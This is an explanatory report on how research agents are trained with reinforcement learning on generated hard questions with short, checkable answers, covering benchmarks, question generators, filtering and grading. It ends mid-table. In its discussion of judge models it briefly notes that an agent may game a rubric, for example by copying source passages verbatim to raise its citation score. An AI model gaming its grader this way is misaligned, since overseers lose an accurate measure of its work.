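# Training Research Agents on Synthesized Questions with Short, Checkable Answers

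## Why research agents are trained on questions with short answers

A research agent is a language model that searches and reads the web over many steps before it answers. OpenAI and Google both sell one called Deep Research. These agents usually produce a report, which is a long, structured, cited answer to an open-ended request with no single correct response. Yet most developers who have published their training methods since 2025 train on short-answer questions, each of which has one brief correct answer such as a name, a date or a number. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, describe this as the norm among openly released agents. The OPPO AI Agent Team (2025), in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, complained that developers had also tested most agents on question answering and paid little attention to reports.

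Developers can grade short-answer questions, so they use them in training as a proxy task, in place of the task they care about. The reason they accept a proxy has to do with how these models learn.

### What the agent does

Shao and colleagues describe an agent that takes one of four actions at each step: think, use a tool, cite or answer. Thinking means writing out reasoning, which stays in the text that the model works from. A tool call is an action outside the model, such as running a search or opening a page. Ordinary software carries out the call and adds the result to the same text, which the model uses to choose its next action. It may search again using a name it has just found, open a second page to confirm the first, or stop and answer. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the question to the final answer.

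Nobody fixes the order of these steps in advance. Isa Fulford, who led OpenAI's Deep Research product with Josh Tobin, argued in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future* that nobody could, because the agent has to change its strategy when a page contains something unexpected. At a startup, Tobin had tried having people write out the sequence of steps and letting language models make the decisions within it. He said this produced a prototype quickly but broke down in real use.

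An agent uses the same loop to answer short questions and to write reports. *QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical short-answer question: who was the architect of the house in which the author of *The Catcher in the Rye* spent several decades? The agent has to identify the author as J. D. Salinger, trace the house to Cornish, New Hampshire, and find a page that names its architect. A user who wants a report on Salinger might ask how his withdrawal from public life changed the way critics read him, and where his biographers disagree. The agent then has to decide which biographies and reviews matter, compare conflicting accounts, and write several pages with a source for each claim. Two good reports could have hardly a sentence in common, while all correct answers to the architect question give the same name.

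### Why every attempt needs a score

Many developers begin with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example rollouts, usually from a stronger model. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, a survey by Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), credits this stage with teaching the format of tool calls and some basic habits of reasoning. But a model that copies finished rollouts gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes, useless search results or sites that block access.

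Reinforcement learning provides that practice. The model makes several attempts at a question, a program scores each one, and the training algorithm makes the choices in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the most common algorithm for this, a score matters only relative to the scores of the other attempts at the same question. An attempt without a score contributes nothing to training. A developer with 5,000 questions who samples eight attempts at each needs 40,000 scores for one pass through the data, so paying experts to read every output isn't feasible.

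With a short answer, the scoring is easy to write down. Li and colleagues give the outcome reward, a score for the final answer alone, as

R(q, τ) = g(ŷ(τ), y\*)

where q is the question, τ is the rollout, ŷ(τ) is the answer at the end of it, y\* is the stored correct answer and g is a function that compares the two. The simplest g is exact match, which gives 1 if the answers are equal after normalization (of capitals and punctuation, for example) and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues stress how little this requires. Nobody has to show the model how an expert would have searched; a question, its answer and a reliable comparison are enough.

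A report has no reference answer y\*. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) attributes the difficulty of evaluating reports to this lack. *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026) adds that quality has many dimensions, including factual support, coverage of the evidence, treatment of contradictions, and coherence, and that their importance varies with the request. A report on Salinger could cite every claim correctly and still miss the main dispute among his biographers. Any single score for it depends on how heavily the grader weighs each failing.

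Developers can use a judge model, a language model that grades another model's output, and give it a rubric, a list of criteria that are often weighted. Shao and colleagues see two obstacles to this. People who ask for research rarely spell out what a good answer would contain, so a fixed list of criteria tends to miss things. The judge also often needs current information that it didn't learn in training. Another risk is that the agent may learn to exploit the rubric. For instance, it can raise its score for citation precision by copying passages from its sources word for word.

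### Hard to find, easy to check

Short answers are attractive because a proposed answer can be easy to check even when the question is very hard. The questions need to be hard, since the agent would learn nothing about long searches from easy ones.

*Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a question from BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions about obscure facts. The question asks for a video game from 1992 and gives clues about its series, including that the first game appears in a well-known record book and that the fifth was the first with a Chinese dub. Someone with only the clues has to search among all the series with a game from that year, while someone given a title can look up its release date and then check the other clues.

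Zeng and colleagues also measured the gap by running three open models as search agents, then prompting the same models to check proposed answers. The table shows the average number of tool calls per question on BrowseComp and on GAIA, an easier set of general assistant tasks.

| Model | BrowseComp, finding | BrowseComp, checking | GAIA, finding | GAIA, checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 75.3 | 18.0 | 17.4 | 10.6 |
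| Qwen3-2507 | 32.4 | 11.3 | 9.7 | 7.9 |
| K2 | 27.8 | 11.2 | 6.2 | 5.8 |

The gap is wide on the hard benchmark and nearly disappears for K2 on the easier one. The table probably understates the gap on BrowseComp. GLM-4.5 got only 19% to 27% of a sample of 100 questions right on a single attempt, depending on the setup, so it needs 75 calls to produce a candidate answer and more to produce a correct one. Zeng and colleagues also found that extra tool calls helped more when used for checking than for further attempts. With eight attempts per question and a majority vote, GLM-4.5 scored 35.7%. About 560 more calls for further attempts raised that to 40.8%, while about 100 for checking the existing candidates raised it to 45%.

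Checking is even easier for a developer who already has the answer, because a training program only compares two short strings, whereas the checking agents in this experiment had to go back to the web.

Other tasks lack this property. Zeng and colleagues mention software security, where writing a program may be fairly simple but showing that it has no vulnerabilities can take a full audit. Reports seem closer to software security. A checker can follow up each citation, but has to redo much of the research to find out whether the report left out something important.

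### From Wikipedia questions to BrowseComp

The early work used existing questions. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, March 2025) trained small models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on two collections: Natural Questions, which has mostly single-fact questions, and HotpotQA, whose multi-hop questions require combining two facts. The model wrote out its reasoning, searched when it needed information, received three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and continued until it answered or ran out of turns. The reward depended only on whether the final answer exactly matched the correct one.

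That was enough to teach the model to search. The 7-billion-parameter model searched more often as training went on. Its best version answered an average of 43.1% of questions correctly across seven question sets, five of which were not used in training. The instruction-tuned version of the same model, without this training, averaged 30.4% when it received passages from one fixed search in advance. *ReSearch* (2025), from the same month, also used reinforcement learning without worked examples of reasoning.

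These questions were not very demanding, though. Li and colleagues place HotpotQA on the second of four levels of difficulty, which covers questions that need several searches but follow a clear path. Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof (2025) also point out in *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* that the answers lie in a fixed set of Wikipedia passages, so an agent never has to work out where on the open web to look.

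BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in April 2025, became the model for much harder questions. It has 1,266 questions on subjects such as entertainment, science, history and politics. According to Allabadi and colleagues, the question writers started from the answer. They chose a person, place or thing, found a combination of properties that only it had, and asked for the thing that fit them all. The answer to one question is a short-lived television series of the 1990s, identified by clues about three of its actors. One came from Tennessee, another had immigrated from the Caribbean, and the third had a father who spent over thirty years in law enforcement. Each clue fits many people, and no single search combines them.

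According to *LakeQA* (2026), the writers then tested each question by running up to five simple searches to confirm that the answer did not turn up, and by checking that the models of the day, including OpenAI's own research agent, failed to answer it. If another person could find the answer within ten minutes, the writer added conditions. Working backwards from an answer makes it easy to be sure that it fits every clue, but harder to rule out other answers on the web that also fit.

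The questions are hard for people as well. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that human searchers who had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up solved 30% of them. According to Allabadi and colleagues, most AI systems in OpenAI's own tests scored below 10%, although the best one, which used specialized methods and a great deal of computation, reached 50%. In August 2025, Allabadi and colleagues tried three other systems, including one from Google and one from Anthropic, on 60 of the questions, and none answered any correctly. The eleven models in *LiveBrowseComp*, from May 2026, scored between 51% and 77%. Part of such a score reflects memory, since one model answered 44.5% of the questions with all search tools switched off and four tries per question.

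A set of 1,266 handwritten questions can test an agent, but it is small for training one, and a developer who trains on it can no longer use it as a test. Developers therefore wrote programs to produce similar questions in bulk.

An alternative to training only on short-answer questions was already known in early 2025. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card*, published that February before both *Search-R1* and BrowseComp, describes training data that ranged from tasks with a stored correct answer to open-ended tasks with rubrics. A reasoning model graded both. The card shows that a leading developer thought rubric-graded tasks worth including, but OpenAI did not disclose the proportions or how much each part helped.

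### The benchmarks

Whether training on short answers produces good reports depends on what one measures, and ten benchmarks supply most of the evidence.

Three of the benchmarks call for short answers. BrowseComp tests persistence in finding one obscure fact. GAIA consists of varied tasks for a general assistant with tools. HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) collects difficult academic questions from experts around the world and depends less on search than the other two. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that access to tools added only 6 to 9 points to the HLE scores of three of the models.

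*AgentFugue* (2026) describes WideSearch as a benchmark that rewards coverage over depth, since the agent has to gather many separate facts, often into a table, without leaving any out. Another benchmark, Mind2Web 2, has 130 long tasks whose answers must meet explicit conditions and cite supporting pages.

The other five score long answers:

- DeepResearch Bench covers general subjects and grades reports on instruction following, comprehensiveness, readability and insight.
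- ScholarQA-CS2 asks for syntheses of scientific literature and also measures how accurate and complete the citations are.
- ResearchQA poses research questions that call for a long answer and grades the answers against rubrics.
- HealthBench covers health care and subtracts points for harmful content, so that a score can fall below zero.
- LiveResearchBench tests cited reports on requests that require current information from the web.

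A developer who trains on short answers assumes that the first group of skills helps with the last. This seems reasonable, because an agent that cannot find facts has nothing to report. Xie and colleagues disagree. They argue that single-answer training does not generalize to the wider range of research tasks, and that a right-or-wrong score gives the model too little information about what it did well. Tobin made a related point when he told Sequoia Capital that "you get what you optimize for", which he meant as advice to train directly on the outcome one wants. Neither argument establishes how large the loss is, which depends on which skills carry over from short-answer questions to reports and on what a reward for the final answer alone leaves out.

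## How hard questions with one answer are generated

Whoever writes a short-answer question decides what an agent has to do to find the answer, and that affects which skills the agent can learn from it. Programs that write questions in bulk tend to work backwards from an answer, as BrowseComp's writers did. They collect facts about an entity (a person, place, organization, event or work) and others connected with it, choose an answer, and then have a language model write the question.

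Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BMGQ*, describe the goal formally. Suppose a program has collected a set of entities V, and a question Q imposes a set of conditions C(Q). The answers to the question are

A = {v ∈ V | v ⊨ C(Q)}

where v ⊨ C(Q) means that v meets every condition. A usable question has exactly one answer, so |A| = 1. Qiu and colleagues also want each clue to be too weak to give the answer away by itself. These aims conflict, since a vaguer clue is harder to search for but also fits more things. The definition also covers only the entities in V, so it doesn't rule out other matches elsewhere on the web.

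The conditions can combine in different ways. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark of questions set in Korean contexts, calls a question "parallel-branching" if the agent has to find the one thing that fits several independent clues, and "multi-hop" if it needs the result of one step to look up the next. The question about Salinger's architect is multi-hop, while BrowseComp's question about a television series and three of its actors is mostly parallel-branching. Of K-BrowseComp's 300 verified questions, 160 are multi-hop and 140 are parallel-branching. A generated question can mix both patterns, and much of the work on generators is about how to mix them without leaving a shortcut to the answer.

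### Sampling questions from a graph

Li, Zhang and Yin (2025), in *WebSailor*, blamed the poor results of open agents on BrowseComp on the questions in their training data. They sort questions into three levels, according to how much uncertainty the agent faces at the start and how hard it is to reduce:

- At Level 1 there is little uncertainty. The model knows the answer already or can find it with one simple search.
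- At Level 2 the agent starts out knowing little, but each step leads clearly to the next. Ordinary multi-hop questions belong here.
- At Level 3 many entities are connected in irregular ways and no path is laid out in advance. The agent has to try leads, drop the bad ones and combine partial findings.

Open agents had trained on the first two levels, and most scored close to zero on BrowseComp. To produce Level 3 questions, Li and colleagues built a dataset called SailorFog-QA in four steps:

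1. A program takes a hard-to-identify entity from Wikidata, a public database of facts.
2. It browses the web for text about that entity and extracts related entities and the relationships between them. These become the nodes and edges of a graph. The program then repeatedly picks an existing node at random and looks for new entities to attach to it. The random choice keeps the graph from growing into one long chain.
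3. It samples a subgraph, which is a small piece of the graph, and uses it to write a question and an answer.
4. It obfuscates the question.

Obfuscation replaces names, dates, places and figures in a question with vaguer descriptions, so that the agent cannot search for them directly, but keeps the underlying facts the same. An exact date becomes "in the early 2010s", the founder of an institution becomes someone with the initial F, and a precise figure becomes "a market share of less than 1%".

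One of the published questions starts from an early Christian hymn by a writer who died around the middle of the fifth century. It asks for the name of a scientific chronology of past environmental conditions that ends in the year the writer died. The answer is *Estimated Tree-Ring Chronology: 300-450 A.D.* Only the year 450 connects the hymn with the chronology, so an agent has to work out which hymn writers fit, find the year each one died, and look for a chronology that ends in the right year. Li and colleagues report that people could not solve such questions within two hours, and that OpenAI's o3 model needed up to 40 tool calls for some of them.

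The other published example is a question whose answer should be a piece of music associated with a South American capital, but the printed answer is "the Rue de Rivoli", a street in Paris. This looks like a mix-up. If the dataset contains the same error, an agent that finds the right piece will score zero.

In a follow-up, *WebSailor-V2*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed the graph, the sampling and the choice of answers. They objected that expanding outwards from a seed mostly produces trees, in which only one route connects any two entities. Real facts often form loops. For example, two footballers may have played for the same club and grown up in the same town. The new program therefore looks for extra connections between nodes to create loops.

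A dense graph contains too many subgraphs to list. The first version tried to list all those with a given number of edges, whereas *WebSailor-V2* takes random walks through the graph and collects subgraphs of different shapes. It then works out how many structural roles each shape contains and spreads the questions evenly over them. A star with one entity at the center and five around it has only two roles, because the outer five are interchangeable. Picking the answer at random would select an outer entity five times out of six. Spreading the questions evenly over the roles means the agent also gets practice at identifying a central entity from those around it.

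Li and colleagues also added other kinds of uncertainty, reasoning that obfuscation exercises only some of the skills an agent needs. When they trained directly on BrowseComp's questions, the results were substantially worse than with their synthetic ones. They guess that the handwritten questions are too few and too irregular for a model to learn a general pattern.

*OpenSeeker* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses an existing graph, the web, with pages as nodes and hyperlinks as edges. A program picks a random page from an archive and follows its links to other pages. The main subject of the first page becomes the answer. A model extracts the entities related to that subject, keeps the connections between them, and writes a question that takes several of those connections to solve. It then rewrites the question, replacing each entity with a vague description. The number of linked pages controls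 the difficulty. About 68 gigabytes of English pages and 9 gigabytes of Chinese pages yielded about 11,700 training examples.

Starting from real links reduces the risk that a model will invent a connection, but a link alone reveals little about how two things are related. Qiu and colleagues note that the Wikipedia article on Japan Airlines links to "mail" and "capital" as well as to Tokyo and a rival airline. Their program drops links to anything that is not a named entity, then uses a second model to check that a sentence on the page supports a specific relationship, such as one thing causing or belonging to another. When they instead chose links by similarity of meaning, the graph around Japan Airlines filled with other airlines, which leads to dull questions with few steps.

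### Adding facts to a simple question

Other programs begin with an easy question and make it harder. *WebDancer* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for E2HQA, one of its two datasets. A model picks an entity in a simple question, searches for information about it, and replaces its name with a description based on what it found. The agent then has to identify the entity from the description before it can answer the original question. For the other dataset, CRAWLQA, GPT-4o writes questions about pages reached by following links from the front pages of informative websites.

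The Salinger question could have started as "Who designed J. D. Salinger's house in Cornish?" The first rewrite would replace Salinger with the author of *The Catcher in the Rye*. The next might replace the novel's title with a description of a 1951 novel about a boy expelled from boarding school. Each rewrite adds a step to the search without changing the answer, so the developer can set the length of the search by choosing how many rewrites to make.

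Gao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ten Turns*, describe a similar generator for an agent called ASearcher. In each round, a model chooses between injection, which adds a new fact about something in the question, and fuzzing, which makes an existing detail vaguer. They started with 14,107 simple questions and applied an average of 6.3 injections and 3.2 fuzzes to each. The 25,624 variations they kept averaged 4.27 injections and 2.10 fuzzes.

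One example begins with "When was Michael P. Hein born?" The first injection replaces the name with a description of a college graduate who was the first County Executive of Ulster County, New York. The second adds his decision to let the Catskill Mountain Railroad keep running between two towns, and the elections of 2016 and 2018. The third round replaces the railroad's name with "a historic mountain railway". The question is now several times as long, but it still names the office and the county, so an agent can ignore the railway, look up who was County Executive of Ulster County in 2016, and find his date of birth. Another example asks where an American Legion building is located, but from the first round on, the question includes the answer, Russellville, Arkansas, unless the stored answer is a street address.

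Tao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *WebShaper*, tried to prevent such problems by writing each question as a formula before putting it into English. They were also worried that a model given a pile of facts may misunderstand how they fit together and write a question that doesn't match its answer. The basic unit of their formulas is the knowledge projection. For a relation R and a set V,

R(V) = {u | ∃v ∈ V, (u, v) ∈ R or (v, u) ∈ R}

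which is everything that stands in relation R to some member of V. If R is "born in", then R({1966}) is everyone born in 1966. Unions of these sets make a condition looser, and intersections add conditions. Their main example asks for players from the 2004–05 season of an East German football team founded in 1966:

T = R_playIn(T₁) ∩ R_playAt({2004, 2005}) ∩ R_bornIn({1900, …, 1999})

T₁ = R_foundIn({1966}) ∩ R_isA({East German football team})

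T₁ is the team, Berliner FC Dynamo, which the agent has to identify first, and T is the set of players who qualify. T has several members here, so a short-answer question would need enough extra conditions to leave only one.

The example also contains mistakes of the kind the formulas were meant to prevent. In one place the paper's formula gives the founding year as 1996. The formula also allows players born in any year of the twentieth century, but the English version limits the players to those "born in 90s", which taken literally means they were fifteen or younger.

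Tao and colleagues made 18,000 simple questions from random walks through linked Wikipedia articles. An agent then expands each question by replacing known values with descriptions. It could replace 1966 with the year in which England won the World Cup, for instance. The answer stays the same because the description still refers to 1966. The formula shows the program where each known value sits, and the program replaces only those at the outer edge of the question. This avoids two faults that Tao and colleagues found in earlier methods:

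- **Redundancy.** A clue that connects two things the agent already knows makes the question longer but adds no step. Their example is that Dynamo Berlin is a football club based in Berlin.
- **Shortcuts.** If a known value is attached directly to the answer, the agent may guess from that clue and skip the rest. The office of County Executive does this in the question about Hein.

However, the agent confirms only that the old value is the right type of thing to fit the new description, not that it is the only thing that fits.

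To test the method, Tao and colleagues trained three models on 5,000 examples from each of several datasets and evaluated them on GAIA. QwQ-32B scored 53.3% after training on WebShaper's questions and 45.6% after training on WebDancer's rewritten questions. The scores were 43.6% and 39.8% for Qwen-2.5-32B, and 45.6% and 44.6% for the larger Qwen-2.5-72B, a difference of one question on the 103-question version of the test. All three models scored lower when the training questions were expanded in plain language, without formulas, and when each question was expanded along a single chain. Careful structure probably helps, but the size of the benefit varies a lot from model to model.

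### Removing clues from a detailed question

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *WebExplorer*, argue that adding a fact at every round makes questions long and unnatural. Their method instead starts with a detailed question and removes clues.

In the first stage, exploration, a model receives the name of an entity from Wikipedia and three sample questions from BrowseComp. It searches and browses as it likes, decides when it has found enough, and writes a question and answer. The record of its searches serves the purpose of a graph, so nobody has to program rules for building one. These first questions drew on several websites but were easy. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, working as a search agent, answered 86.6% of them, compared with 12.2% on BrowseComp. Liu and colleagues attribute the high score to distinctive details in the questions that led straight to the right page.

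WebExplorer's second stage, evolution, gives the model its earlier findings and asks it to make the question harder over up to five rounds. The model can remove clues, make dates, names and places vaguer, or search for other ways to describe something. Searching can bring in new facts, so WebExplorer and ASearcher can both add facts and blur details, but they do so in different proportions. ASearcher adds facts about twice as often as it blurs details, while WebExplorer mainly removes or disguises information.

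Liu and colleagues show the effect with a question built from the topic of the Brazilian national football team. It asks in which minute someone scored a goal. The chain of facts begins with the 1950 World Cup in Brazil, where George Reader refereed the deciding match. Reader was later chairman of Southampton, which beat Manchester United in the 1976 FA Cup final. Bobby Stokes scored the winning goal in the 83rd minute, which is the answer.

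| What the agent has to identify | Clues in the first version | Clues in the final version |
|---|---|---|
| The 1950 World Cup | A match whose official attendance is still a World Cup record | The only World Cup format without a knockout final |
| George Reader | The oldest person to referee a World Cup final; chairman of a club exactly 26 years later | "A match official" who later "guided" a club |
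| The 1976 final | An FA Cup final that Manchester United lost | A Second Division club's win over a "First Division giant"; the last "such occasion" the monarch attended |
| Bobby Stokes | Born in an area that joined its present city in 1920; died at 44 | Rejected by the club he supported as a child; came from a district that joined an old naval city two decades into the century |

The first version has several possible starting points. The attendance record and the oldest referee are facts that people put in lists, so one search for either should lead to the 1950 match. An agent could also skip the World Cup by starting from Manchester United, going through the few FA Cup finals the club has lost, and looking for a winning goalscorer who died at 44.

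The final version closes most of these routes. It no longer names Manchester United or the FA Cup, and the phrase "such an occasion" doesn't make clear that the match was a cup final. It omits Reader's age record and the age at which Stokes died. It also drops the word "chairman", and "guided" may well lead the agent to look for a manager. It gives the year 1920 only as "two decades into the 20th century", which is much less useful as a search term.

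The question still allows some shortcuts. The World Cup clue leads quickly to 1950, although the agent then has to consider every match official at the tournament. The agent can also guess from the two divisions and the monarch that the match was an English cup final, then search for the last one Queen Elizabeth II attended, which leads to 1976 without going through Brazil.

Each round changes only the descriptions of the tournament, the club and the scorer, so the question is still about the same goal and the program can keep the stored answer. This works as long as the new description fits no other goal. Developers prompt the model to keep the answer unique, but it can fail to do so, which is one reason they filter the results afterwards.

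### Harder questions and longer searches

Liu and colleagues compared their questions with those from four other generators by having Claude 4 Sonnet answer them all. A turn in the table is one round of tool use.

| Questions | Accuracy | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| WebExplorer, before evolution | 86.6% | 7.9 |
| WebExplorer, after evolution | 67.1% | 9.9 |
| WebShaper | 67.4% | 8.4 |
| WebDancer | 62.0% | 5.4 |
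| ASearcher | 62.0% | 6.5 |
| SailorFog-QA | 35.0% | 8.2 |

Evolution made WebExplorer's questions harder and the searches longer. The questions take 9.9 turns, the most in the table, and Liu and colleagues treat this as evidence that they are more complex than the others. But judged by accuracy, SailorFog-QA's questions are far harder, and they take fewer turns. WebDancer's questions are also slightly harder than WebExplorer's and take little more than half as many turns. Harder questions evidently don't always need longer searches, so a developer who selects for one will not necessarily get the other.

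A hard question can have a short search if the agent soon finds something that roughly fits the vague clues and stops there, and a long search may consist of many easy steps. If the stored answer is wrong, or is one of several correct answers, the agent can be marked wrong even if it searches well. The 35.0% accuracy on SailorFog-QA could therefore reflect hard questions, faulty ones, or both.

The length of a search also depends on where the evidence is. In *SearchArt*, the Huawei Cloud Post-Training Team (2026) points out that even a complicated set of relationships is easy to work out if one or two pages contain most of the facts. For example, six obscure clues about a scientist take little searching to resolve if a single biography mentions them all. The team therefore ranks subgraphs by how widely their evidence is spread across sources, as well as by the depth, width and density of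 their connections.

*SearchArt*'s measure of spread seems to be backwards. The paper treats high scores as a sign of widely spread evidence, but the formula counts the facts from each source and divides the standard deviation of those counts by their mean. Twelve facts spread evenly over four sources score 0, while nine from one source and one from each of the other three score about 1.15. Unless the program reverses the score at some point, it favors the concentrated evidence it was meant to avoid.

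*FORT-Searcher* (2026) argues more broadly against judging questions by their structure. A question with many clues and a long chain of evidence can still have a shortcut, because an agent may already know part of the answer or find a page that makes most of the clues unnecessary. The Queen's last cup final is one such shortcut. *FORT-Searcher* therefore runs a strong search agent on each draft question, checks how it reaches the answer, and rewrites the question if the agent found a shortcut.

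### How far the questions resemble what people ask

These generators differ, but they produce much the same kind of question. Each question contains several clues that together identify one entity or one fact about it, though each clue is of little use alone.

People sometimes ask questions like this, usually when they half remember something. One BrowseComp question asks for a fictional character who is known for his humor, sometimes addresses the audience, once received help from selfless ascetics, and had a television show with fewer than 50 episodes. The answer is Plastic Man, and someone trying to recall a childhood cartoon might ask something similar. But that person would mention every detail they remembered, while a generator starts from the answer and picks descriptions that are hard to search for. Probably no one would want to know which tree-ring chronology ends in the year a hymn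 writer died. Liu and colleagues accept that such hard questions are rare in normal use, but defend them as a way to train agents that search better than people can.

The requests in *MiroEval* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, suggest what people more often want. Of its 100 requests, 65 are modeled on what users asked during a private test, and the rest were generated from current topics on the web. The largest groups are decisions and recommendations (17), comparisons (16), and listing or checking facts (15). Policy analysis, explanations of causes, and surveys of a subject make up another 34. The set is small and its designers influenced the mix, but only the requests to list or check facts resemble short-answer questions.

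*DeepSearchQA* (2026) argues that questions with a single answer reward "finding the needle in the haystack", whereas many users need an exhaustive search. An agent can stop once it has found the one chronology that matches its clues, but an agent listing every product recalled in a given year has to keep searching after it finds the first one and judge when the list is complete.

*SearchArt* has an example of a more typical request. A user wonders whether to replace two 27-inch 4K monitors with a single 32-inch one, for programming, spreadsheets and occasional games, and wants the agent to consider price, desk space and other buyers' experiences. Nothing in the request is disguised, so the agent can search for the products directly, but it must judge which considerations matter most to this user and how to weigh them when reviewers disagree. An obfuscated question makes clear exactly what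 would count as an answer, but the agent has to work out what the clues refer to.

Both tasks involve much the same searching, but finding Bobby Stokes's goal doesn't require weighing considerations. The Huawei team put a search agent online, collected users' requests, and had a model write more in the same style to train on alongside the obfuscated questions.

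## How questions are filtered and answers are graded

Developers filter questions before training because question generators make mistakes and a training run uses thousands of questions that nobody has read. They want each question to have a correct stored answer and no other answer that fits. They also want questions that the model can't answer from memory and that it gets right on some attempts but not all. These last two properties depend on the model as well as the question, so developers have to test them again for each new model.

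### Checking the stored answer

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), whose paper *TRACE* describes a training method for search agents, put most of their effort into the stored answer. They make questions from a fixed collection of documents. For each starting document, a program retrieves similar ones, and a model writes a question, an answer and the reasoning that connects them. The question must follow one of five templates, which ask for a fact about a disguised entity, the one entity that meets conditions from different documents, a count, a comparison, or the creator of something described only vaguely.

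Each draft then goes through three checks:

1. A program confirms that the reasoning cites at least two different web addresses.
2. A model rejects the draft if the question contains its own answer, if one source is enough to solve it, if a trivial search would find the answer, or if the sources don't support the answer. The generator receives the reason and gets a limited number of further tries.
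3. A separate model call receives the question and the sources, but not the proposed answer, and works out an answer from scratch. The program discards the question unless the two answers roughly match.

Hiding the proposed answer matters because a checker that sees it may just find reasons to accept it. If several drafts about the same document survive, the program keeps the highest-scoring one. Longer reasoning and more sources raise the score, and longer answers lower it.

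Du and colleagues apply a similar test to OpenSeeker's questions. They keep a question q only if

π(q | G) = y

where π is a strong model, G is the graph from which the question was written and y is the stored answer. Both tests catch questions whose reasoning is broken. But the checker sees only the material that the generator used, so neither test can reveal a second answer elsewhere on the web.

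The check for trivial searches also seems to let some questions through. In two of the five successful rollouts that Tao and colleagues print, the agent pasted the whole question into its first search and the answer came up.

### Looking for a second answer

A question can stop having a unique answer when a model puts it into words. *LoHoSearch (2026)* points out that only one node may fit a piece of a graph, while the English question written from it is ambiguous. *FORT-Searcher* gives the example of a politician who held office in "a region" and whose party had its headquarters in "a certain European capital". An unrelated person also fit these broad descriptions. The repaired question places the headquarters in the capital of a federal republic in Central Europe, and the office in a federated state.

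The usual way to find such faults is to have several agents attempt the question and check the answers that differ from the stored one. For *LoHoSearch*, a program judges whether any of these answers meets all the conditions, and drops the question if one does. For *EvoBrowseComp*, a machine-made benchmark, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) count votes instead. Six models answer each question three times, and the program discards the question if more than 80% of the 18 answers (at least 15) are the same "wrong" one. A question with two valid answers, each found nine times, therefore passes.

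Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *CMASS*, set a much stricter standard when they adapted four existing question sets to a fixed collection of 553 million documents. For every plausible alternative answer, the auditing agent has to find evidence that it fails at least one condition. If the agent finds no evidence either way, the alternative stays open and the question cannot pass. A second agent then searches for more alternatives, a third checks the evidence for each decision, and one of the researchers reviews the result. Even so, they describe the search for missing members of a list as a best effort, since no one has read every document. This work produced 423 questions, and a developer who needs tens of thousands is unlikely to check each one this thoroughly.

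### Testing for memory and difficulty

Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) filtered existing questions for *Rufus-Air*, an open training recipe from Amazon, by having their own model try them. They took 36,614 candidates from MiroVerse, a public collection, after excluding questions that required images and groups of questions that a stand-in model almost never solved.

The model first attempted each question eight times without tools. Chang and colleagues dropped any question that it answered correctly even once, which removed about a quarter. The model then made eight attempts with tools, and they kept the questions that it solved one, two or three times. If the percentages they report refer to the questions left after the first pass, the numbers work out roughly as follows:

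| Result | Questions | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Solved at least once without tools | 9,200 | Dropped |
| Never solved with tools | 4,300 | Dropped |
| Solved 1 to 3 times out of 8 | 2,200 | Kept |
| Solved 4 to 7 times out of 8 | 12,400 | Dropped |
| Solved all 8 times | 8,600 | Dropped |

Only about 6% of the candidate questions passed the filter. GRPO learns from differences between attempts, so questions that the model always or never solves are useless for training. Questions it solved four to seven times could have been useful, but a rollout can involve 100 tool calls, and Chang and colleagues preferred to use rollouts on harder questions.

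The reliability of the test without tools depends on the number of attempts and the model that makes them. If a model can answer a question from memory one time in ten, there is a 43% chance that it will fail eight attempts in a row and the question will pass the filter. The choice of model matters even more. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues tested several models without tools on 80 questions adapted from BrowseComp. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 52.5% of them and Qwen 3.5 9B answered 5.0%, so a filter based on the smaller model would let through many questions that the larger one can answer without tools.

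Memory can also help an agent partway through a search. *FORT-Searcher* measures how often an agent names the correct answer before any page it has retrieved contains it. On OpenSeeker's questions this happened in 31.9% of successful rollouts by a large Qwen model, even though Du and colleagues had removed questions that a strong model could answer without tools. The Qwen model is newer and may know more than the one used for filtering. The first few searches may also narrow the possibilities enough for it to recall the answer.

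The difficulty filter can also favor faulty questions. Suppose a question has three valid answers but only one is stored, and the agent always finds one of the three, each equally often. The agent then appears to succeed a third of the time, and the question has about a 70% chance of landing in Rufus-Air's range of one to three successes. If the same question had a single answer, the agent would solve it every time and the filter would drop it as too easy.

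Wrong stored answers can get through in the same way. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision? (2026)* distinguishes wrong answers that the model sometimes produces from those it never produces. Requiring at least one success removes questions with the second kind of wrong answer, but keeps those where the model sometimes makes the same mistake as the generator. Training then rewards that mistake.

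Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, reduced both risks. They first had Gemini 2.5 Pro remove ambiguous or badly formed questions and those with wrong answers. Their own model then made 256 attempts at each remaining question. They kept harder, synthesized questions with a success rate between 2.5% and 10%, and older, easier ones with a rate between 2.5% and 50%. This left 5,512 questions. The lower limit requires at least seven successes, so one lucky match is not enough. But 256 attempts at each of roughly 12,000 questions comes to about three million rollouts, compared with around half a million for Rufus-Air's two passes.

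### How many faulty questions remain

The most direct evidence comes from a manual audit of the questions in *FORT-Searcher*. *FORT-Searcher* rewrites drafts that a search agent solves too easily and repairs those the agent cannot solve. Three annotators with research training then checked samples of 50 questions without knowing which group each question came from or whether it had been rewritten.

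| Questions | Correct answer | Only one answer | Unambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged | 96% | 94% | 92% |
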